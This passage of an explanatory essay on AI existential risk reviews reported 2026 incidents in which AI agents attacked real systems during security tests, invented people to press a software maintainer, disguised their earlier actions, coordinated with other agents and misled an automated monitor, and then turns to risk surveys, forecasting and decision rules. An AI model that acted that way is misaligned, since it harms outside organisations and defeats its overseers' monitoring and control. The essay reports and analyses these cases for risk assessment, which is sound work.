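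|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Insisted that it was in a simulation and continued |
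| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic revised that judgement and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

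Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs one at a time were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and had pursued its task recklessly. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

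These results are also a reason for caution about the Hugging Face attack, because Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives depends largely on the same kind of written reasoning. Such reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated, and the monitor raised no alarm.

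Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The British case is less reassuring about the same model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security challenge. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

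In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages and accounts for other agents, and some of those agents used them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Errors in some prompts had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

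How often this happens depends on the conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use. AISI's runs combined a hard task with open internet access, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

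### Alignment failure or security failure?

Many safety researchers see the incidents as large-scale cases of AI agents pursuing goals in misaligned ways. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes autonomous swarms that coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this reading. It found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the company's systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced some of the cheating.

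Security specialists tend to blame the companies' inadequate precautions. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face case was more about containment than about the attacker, and that outcomes still depend on long-established security principles. There is good evidence for this view. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, and that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The monitoring result may be too optimistic, though, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

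In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that the incidents are primarily about security. But they don't think companies can simply apply thirty-year-old methods to AI, because restricting and monitoring capable agents, which researchers call AI control, remains an unsolved problem. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's capabilities if companies and governments invest enough in it.

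Kapoor and Narayanan also agree with safety researchers that the need is urgent, but they expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control rather than alignment. Companies need better methods for more capable agents, usable tools based on existing methods, and internal rules requiring staff to use those tools. The two would also make companies liable for what their agents do.

They disagree with safety researchers mainly about what a rogue agent could do. They think safety researchers assume an endless list of possible harms and so treat such agents as inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each one. Cyberattacks are urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, and biological and military risks need their own defences.

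This is sensible for foreseeable dangers, and blocking the means of doing harm works whatever an agent's goals are. But OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain its agents, and they still escaped through weaknesses nobody knew about. If that can happen in cybersecurity, where defenders have decades of experience, a list of specific dangers probably isn't enough. Control and alignment also depend on each other, since monitoring a system is much harder when it is trying to evade the monitor.

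Kapoor and Narayanan admit mistakes in their original thesis that AI is a normal technology. They paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI, as opposed to deploying it widely, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would develop, and so how fast it could improve at hacking.

They think the incidents support their view that progress is continuous, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. That is partly right, since the warnings did come before a disaster. But gradual progress gives people time to respond only if they are looking for warnings, and these were slow to reach anyone who could act on them. Almost ten weeks passed between the first known message at OpenAI and the alert on 19 July.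 Anthropic's earliest case dates from January, but the company didn't find it until August. Two of the organisations that Claude had entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

### Did the systems go rogue?

Much of the coverage used the word "rogue". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote of "rogue AI agents" in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the word for the British case.

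In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of AI going rogue contradicts itself. It assumes a machine intelligent enough to handle almost anything in the real world but unable to see when following an instruction literally has become absurd. They say a truly general intelligence would question the instruction. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from what came before but can't recognise that the story no longer makes sense. On this view, an agent that attacks a company to pass a test has reached the limits of its intelligence rather than rebelled.

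The description fits many of the agents well. They pursued an impossible task for days, and copies of Mythos 5 recognised real systems more easily when they hadn't seen the story so far. It is a worse fit for the agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, or the research model that stopped when it realised its target was real. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were only continuing a different kind of story, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would count against their theory.

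Archer and Suhendra's argument doesn't remove the danger, and they accept that AI still poses risks. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AI being able to reflect on its purposes. If Archer and Suhendra are right, more capable models might pursue mistaken plans more effectively.

Others object to the word "rogue" because it hides the role of the companies that make AI. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. He describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this months before the public did. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* argues that people who talk about AI as if it emerged by itself lose sight of the companies that design it.

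The dispute over whether the agents went rogue is partly about definitions. They did if "rogue" means taking harmful actions that nobody authorised, but there is no evidence that they did if it means having a lasting purpose opposed to human control. Who was responsible is a separate question. OpenAI chose to run the tests without its usual monitoring, and it remains responsible for that choice under either definition.

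"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. For several days nobody was directing or correcting the agents at OpenAI, but staff could still stop them once they knew what was happening. Because staff could regain control, the incidents don't meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts the incidents at Level 2 on IST's scale of warning levels from 0 to 4. Level 2 includes isolated incidents outside research settings.

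### What the incidents should change

The incidents are evidence for some steps in the argument that AI could end human control, but not for others.

| Step | Evidence from the incidents |
|---|---|
| Agents take harmful actions that nobody authorised | Strong, in all the cases |
| Agents coordinate without permission | Strong at OpenAI, limited at AISI, none in Anthropic's four cases |
| Agents disregard evidence that their surroundings are real | Strong for Mythos 5; many of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real and attacked anyway |
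| Agents seek access and resources as a means to an end | Good, but only in pursuit of short-term tasks |
| Agents deceive people | Clear at AISI; OpenAI's agents mostly tried to deceive automated checks |
| Agents survive independently of their developers | None; they depended on computers that developers and testers could shut down |
| Agents intend to disempower humanity | None |
| The loss of control is irreversible | None; people stopped the agents |

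Of the 100 Hugging Face attackers whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This is relevant to the instrumental convergence thesis, but the thesis is about many different goals, and nearly all of these agents wanted to pass the same test, so the finding shows only what one goal can lead to. Some agents also agreed to experiments that would end their own runs, usually because they thought they had little chance of passing anyway. This is compatible with the thesis, which treats survival as a means to other goals, but it doesn't look like a drive to survive in all circumstances.

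In the three-factor formula, the incidents mainly affect the second factor, the chance that highly capable AI becomes uncontrolled. If they raise your estimate of that chance from 20% to 30% and the other two factors stay the same, your estimate of the total risk rises by half. They provide very little evidence about the third factor, whether a loss of control would be permanent.

Reasonable people can still disagree about how much these incidents should change their estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety researcher and a security engineer each start with a 10% probability that people will permanently lose control of much more capable AI. Both think there was an 80% chance of seeing incidents like these by now if the danger is real. The researcher thinks the chance would have been only 20% if it weren't. The engineer puts it at 60%, because impossible tasks and missing safeguards might cause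 such behaviour even if people will be able to control later systems.

Under Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies the prior odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the engineer by 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.3. If both start at 10%, the researcher's estimate rises to 31% and the engineer's to 13%. The table shows the results for other starting points. All of these numbers are invented.

| Starting estimate | After the researcher's update | After the engineer's update |
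|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% |

The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases are not three independent pieces of evidence, because knowing about one makes the others less surprising. All the cases come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, many involved tasks with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 was responsible for the most worrying behaviour at both Anthropic and AISI. Applying the researcher's ratio three times, which would raise a probability of 10% to 88%, would therefore overstate the evidence.

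The researcher and the engineer disagree only about how likely the incidents would be if the danger weren't real, and some of that disagreement can be tested. If the engineer is right, the behaviour should become rare once developers fix the tasks, the training and the safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is a clear improvement, but it is still high. It is also hard to interpret because, before doing harm, the newer models always said that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

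According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would do something worse in different circumstances. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not include that question. The engineer's smaller update would look more reasonable if the same agents refused to cause serious harm even when it would help them pass a test, while the researcher's larger update would look more reasonable if they went ahead.

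## Putting a number on the risk: surveys, forecasting tournaments and their reliability

The researcher and the engineer who updated on the 2026 incidents each needed a starting estimate. AI researchers, professional forecasters and company insiders have published many estimates, ranging from well under 1% to one in three. These are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and different periods, and some specify no period.

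### What AI researchers answer

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

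The question set no time limit, so someone expecting disaster within ten years and someone expecting it within five hundred could both have answered 10%. Grace and colleagues put two other versions to separate random groups. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI raised it to 10%. The narrower question should not have produced a higher median, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism probably made disaster easier to imagine.

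This sensitivity to wording lends some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports little concern about extinction among them. The two results are compatible because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name disinformation, which is already happening.

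Risk estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. People who choose to work on a danger usually think it is large. National security specialists are less committed to either side and know more about how governments respond to threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years, and that a sizeable minority feared it would escape human control.

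Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This opinion about policy is hard to turn into a probability, because one person might want a slowdown over a 1% risk while another might accept a 20% risk for the benefits.

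### The tournament and its follow-ups

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument would bring people's estimates together. Over four months in 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, explained them and debated them in teams. The debate barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on the risk from AI. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

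Later writers often quote only one side of this result. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI. That is the experts' figure.

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why the groups disagreed. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the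 gap between the groups by only about 5%, or one percentage point.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics also thought serious harm was possible, but mostly expected any such harm to come later or to stop short of extinction.

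Expectations about the speed of AI progress may once have explained part of the difference. When the institute scored the tournament's early questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

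By spring 2026 the order had reversed, with superforecasters expecting faster progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If superforecasters are still less worried than experts, it can no longer be because they expect slower progress.

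Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In April 2026 the longest such task took an expert 1.5 hours, and the groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were about 3.5 hours. If that length kept doubling about every four months, the rate METR has measured for recent models, it would reach about six hours by then.

Forecasts of self-improvement are further apart. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experts and superforecasters in August 2025 gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The forecasts concern different events, and Clark helps run an AI company, but they were also made nine months apart, during a period of rapid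 progress.

Survey results can also be reported incorrectly. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a long-running expert panel, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A commenter who checked the full report argued that this summary probably misreported the experts' answers.

### A million deaths is not extinction

A study by Saeri and colleagues gives some of the most alarming percentages, but for a much smaller disaster. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, they put the chance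 at 21.5%. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophic" here meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By the comparison Carlsmith used, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than that. Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, and civilisation recovered. The 24 percentages also can't be added together, because the categories overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI would belong in at least two of them. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The figures suggest that many experts expect serious harm soon, but they don't measure how many expect it to be permanent.

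### Asking the machines

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question as Grace and colleagues, word for word and again with no time limit. The median answer was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models answering between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. When asked to choose the most likely cause from four options, the models chose loss of control 88% of the time.

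Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. Developers train their models on much the same writing, including published surveys of experts. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models may have repeated an average of what people have written. Alignment methods may also have pushed them towards similar answers.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, then n sources are worth about

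n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, 241 models would be worth about two. The narrow spread is therefore no reason to trust the 10%.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer kept the same best guess but raised the upper end of their range. But newer models didn't give higher estimates, which they probably would have if more capable models were better at recognizing a real danger. For now, the study is better evidence about how models are trained than about the risk of extinction.

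### Personal estimates since September 2026

Individual estimates reached a mass audience in September, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest. People in the industry call such an estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The table lists Hubinger's estimate and three that followed.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
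|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | Within ten years, depending "on what we do next" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |

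Hubinger's estimate comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Christiano's warning comes from Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Turner's estimate comes from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three*, and Nanda's from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Turner proved the power-seeking theorems and later warned against relying on them. Nanda had earlier put the risk by 2070 at 9% in his review of Carlsmith's report.

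Older figures are even vaguer. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025 put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's description could include outcomes in which most people survive.

Christiano also expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. This is a conditional estimate, which can be very high even when the overall risk is modest. For example, if there is a 20% chance that people build superintelligence this way, and a 90% chance of disaster if they do, the risk by this route is 18%.

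Time spans are also easily misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticises Hubinger's figure but restates it as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030, whereas Hubinger had said within a decade. Shortening the period to about four years raises the yearly risk from 1% to 2.6%.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because none of three ways of justifying a probability works for this risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no such reference class for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit Earth because they have a well-tested theory of how it moves, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which would deserve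 trust if the people making it had a good record on similar questions, but such questions come up too rarely for them to have one.

Forecasts of very small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If the forecaster is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. It would take roughly that many questions, all ending without a disaster, to cast serious doubt on the 1% estimate. For an estimate of 0.1%, it would take about 3,000. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections and economies, where probabilities are rarely so extreme, so their record doesn't show that they can tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk.

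Publicity in September brought similar complaints. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public treats an alignment scientist's 10% as an expert measurement, though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of quantifying the risk by asking "why not just make up a number". Axios notes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, whereas aeroplane passengers would take a 10% risk as a reason not to board.

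One reply is that governments still make a judgement about the risk when they leave out the number. A government that ignores the danger is acting as if the probability were small, and it has no better set of comparable cases to support that belief. An unreliable estimate could also be too low as well as too high. If an estimate of 5% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 50%.

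Forecasters have a track record on nearer-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so being worried hadn't stopped them from forecasting capabilities well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. This record gives some reason to trust forecasts of the first factor in the risk formula, whether people will build highly capable AI. It gives much less reason to trust forecasts of the other two, which depend partly on how society reacts, and forecasters misjudged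 public attention.

Researchers can also ask about harms that are easier to observe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Researchers will eventually be able to score that forecast against what happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no estimate is precise enough to support a policy that makes sense if the risk is 10% but not if it is 5%. Their argument is weaker against rough comparisons, such as whether the risk from AI is larger than the natural risk of extinction, because an estimate can be several times too high and still give the right answer.

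### The same answers, summarised three ways

Even a fixed set of answers has no single headline figure. The twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave totals from 0.00002% to 77%. (Two gave only limits, "more than 77%" and "less than 0.001%", and the calculation below treats those as exact.) The mean adds the answers and divides by twelve, and the median is the midpoint of the ranked list. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes their geometric mean:

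O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

The combined probability is then O/(1 + O).

| Answers included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 16.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Without the lowest (Thorstad) | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Without the highest (Soares) | 11.3% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

The mean is thirteen times the geometric figure, although both are calculated from the same answers. High answers dominate the mean, and those of Soares and Kokotajlo alone account for 70% of it. The geometric method is very sensitive to answers near zero, and leaving out Thorstad's more than doubles the result. The method fails on Grace and colleagues' survey, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined figure zero.

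The best way to combine estimates depends on why people disagree. If each reviewer has a different theory and you think each theory is equally likely to be right, your probability should be the mean of theirs. If they are all making noisy guesses from the same evidence, the median or the geometric mean is more sensible, because one wild guess shouldn't decide the result. The dispute over AI looks more like a clash of theories, which favours the mean, but giving every theory equal weight is a strong assumption. The most transparent option is to report the median along with the spread of estimates.

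### Headline figures against the natural bound

The next table shows the main estimates as constant yearly rates, alongside the two upper limits on the natural extinction rate given at the start: 1 in 14,000 a year (conservative) and 1 in 87,000 a year (probable). For questions that set no time limit, the rates are based on a period of one century.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly rate | Multiple of conservative ceiling | Multiple of probable ceiling |
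|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | 78 years | 0.005% | 0.7 | 4 |
| Tournament experts' median, 3% | 78 years | 0.04% | 5 | 34 |
| AI researchers' median, 5% | 100 years (assumed) | 0.05% | 7 | 45 |
| Language models' median, 10% | 100 years (assumed) | 0.1% | 15 | 92 |
| AI researchers' mean, 16.2% | 100 years (assumed) | 0.2% | 25 | 150 |
| Hubinger, 10% | 10 years | 1% | 150 | 910 |
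| Turner, one in three | 10 years | 4% | 560 | 3,500 |

The comparison depends heavily on the assumed period of a century. If the language models' 10% covered a thousand years, it would be only 1.5 times the conservative ceiling. The estimates from AI researchers and language models also include disempowerment, which the ceilings don't. Saeri and colleagues' percentages don't belong in the table because humanity could recover from most of the disasters they cover.

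Every estimate except the superforecasters' passes the lower test for a material change, 0.7% over a century. Theirs, at about 0.5%, narrowly fails. But the test uses the highest natural rate that the record plausibly allows, and 0.5% is nearly fifty times Ord's estimate for all natural causes. The superforecasters were the more sceptical group in the tournament, yet they still put AI well ahead of nuclear war, at 0.074%, and engineered pathogens, at 0.01%.

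The results differ under the stricter test, which requires a risk of about 9% over a century. The estimates from the superforecasters, the tournament's experts and the median AI researcher all fall below that threshold. The language models' estimates barely pass, and only if they refer to the risk over a century.

The lower test also leaves some room for error, since it is met unless the AI researchers' 5% is at least about seven times too high. A critic who thinks that alarming questions and worried respondents have inflated the surveys' estimates tenfold can therefore deny, without contradiction, that they show a material change. A risk that small could still be worth reducing. Gowers points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

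## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown: expected value, precaution and resilience

A government deciding whether to slow AI down has to choose among estimates of the chance of disaster that run from well under 1% to one in three, and nobody can yet show which is right. This is deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values. Ordinary risk is easier to handle because the odds are known, as in roulette. With AI, experts disagree about how the technology will develop, about how likely disaster is even if they share a model, and about how much weight to give people who don't exist yet.

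When the probabilities are unknown, you can still make a best guess by averaging the models, weighting each by how much you trust it. This always gives an answer, but two equally defensible guesses can lead to opposite decisions. Several other decision rules don't require probabilities.

### One table and four rules

Suppose a government can let AI development continue at full speed or slow it down. The table gives the loss in each case, on a scale where 100 is an existential catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

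| | Danger is real | Danger isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 60 | 10 |

Slowing down loses 10 in delayed benefits whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, slowing down also halves the expected harm from 100 to 50, so the total loss is 60.

A choice's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the expected loss is 100p from continuing and 60p + 10(1 − p) from slowing down, so slowing down is better when p is above 20%.

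The worst-case rule, a strict form of precaution, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It favours slowing down even if p is one in a million, because 60 is less than 100. But the result depends on which outcomes are listed. If a badly run slowdown could end in war or permanent dictatorship, both options might have a worst case of 100, and the rule would favour neither.

Another rule minimises regret, which is how much worse you do than if you had known the truth. Continuing leads to a regret of 40 if the danger is real, while slowing down leads to a regret of 10 if it isn't. Because continuing risks the larger regret, this rule also favours slowing down.

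The least-regret and worst-case rules lead to different choices when slowing down barely reduces the loss. Suppose it cuts the loss from 100 to only 95, including the cost of delay. The worst-case rule still favours slowing down, but the largest regret is now 10 for slowing down and 5 for continuing, so the least-regret rule favours continuing. Expected value also favours continuing unless p is above two-thirds.

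The last approach sets a tolerable loss for each case and looks for an option that stays within the limits whichever model is right. If the limits are 70 when the danger is real and 5 when it isn't, both original options fail, which is a reason to look for others. A government could build the means to slow AI down and use them only if warnings appear. If this option loses 65 when the danger is real and 3 when it isn't, it stays within both limits.

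| Rule | Choice between the original two | Choice with "prepare" added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 5% | Continue | Continue |
| Expected value, p = 10% | Continue | Prepare |
| Expected value, p = 30% | Slow down | Prepare |
| Worst case | Slow down | Slow down |
| Least regret | Slow down | Prepare |
| Tolerable in both cases | Neither | Prepare |

Preparation does well here because its numbers depend on warnings coming in time and people acting on them. If either doesn't happen and the danger is real, its loss is close to 100. The assumption is optimistic, since the first warnings at OpenAI in 2026 took almost ten weeks to reach anyone who acted.

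The choice depends as much on the values assigned to outcomes as on their probabilities. If an existential catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, while delay still counts as a loss of 10 and halves the harm, the probability above which slowing down has the higher expected value falls from 20% to 2%.

### Jones on what survival is worth

Economists have tried to set the scale by asking what people would give up to stay alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Over 40 years, a 1% yearly risk adds up to about one in three, while growth of 10% a year would make people about 45 times richer. He found that the right choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A one-in-three risk of extinction can be worth taking if every doubling of income adds the same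 amount of wellbeing, but the acceptable risk is much smaller if the benefits of wealth level off.

A simplified version shows why. Let c be income as a multiple of today's, and let the value of a year of life be either 4.5 + ln(c), which grows without limit, or 5.5 − 1/c, which never exceeds 5.5. Both give 4.5 at today's income, which is roughly what American regulators' figures imply. Death counts as zero. The largest one-off risk worth taking is then 1 − 4.5/u, where u is the value of a year of life if all goes well.

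| If AI succeeds | Value grows without limit | Value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises 45-fold | 46% | 18% |
| Income rises 1,000-fold | 61% | 18% |
| Income rises 45-fold and lives last twice as long | 73% | 59% |

The last row reflects another of Jones's findings, that large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. The gamble could then save lives as well as end them, so the declining value of extra money is no longer enough reason to reject it. But this calculation counts only the people who take the gamble, not anyone who would have been born later.

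Jones's next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that people will build AI anyway and works out how much to spend on making it safer. It values an average American life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

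What people would pay to remove a risk isn't what they should spend, because spending may not work. The condition for the best share of income to spend, s, is:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values, 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%. The full model gives spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Most of the difference comes from η, which is about 0.28 in the full model, and nobody has measured it.

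Jones also ran ten million simulations with a wide range of inputs. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or about $850 per American per year. But in a third of the runs the best share was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. None of these estimates gives weight to future generations. Valuing one future generation the size of the present one raises the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

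With his other baseline assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about a third of a percent. The AI researchers' median of 5%, spread over a century, is about 0.5% a decade, which would justify spending around 8% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is only about 0.05% a decade, which would justify no spending. Many published estimates therefore make a strong case for large spending, but not all do, even if nobody disputes η.

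### Extreme tails and tiny probabilities

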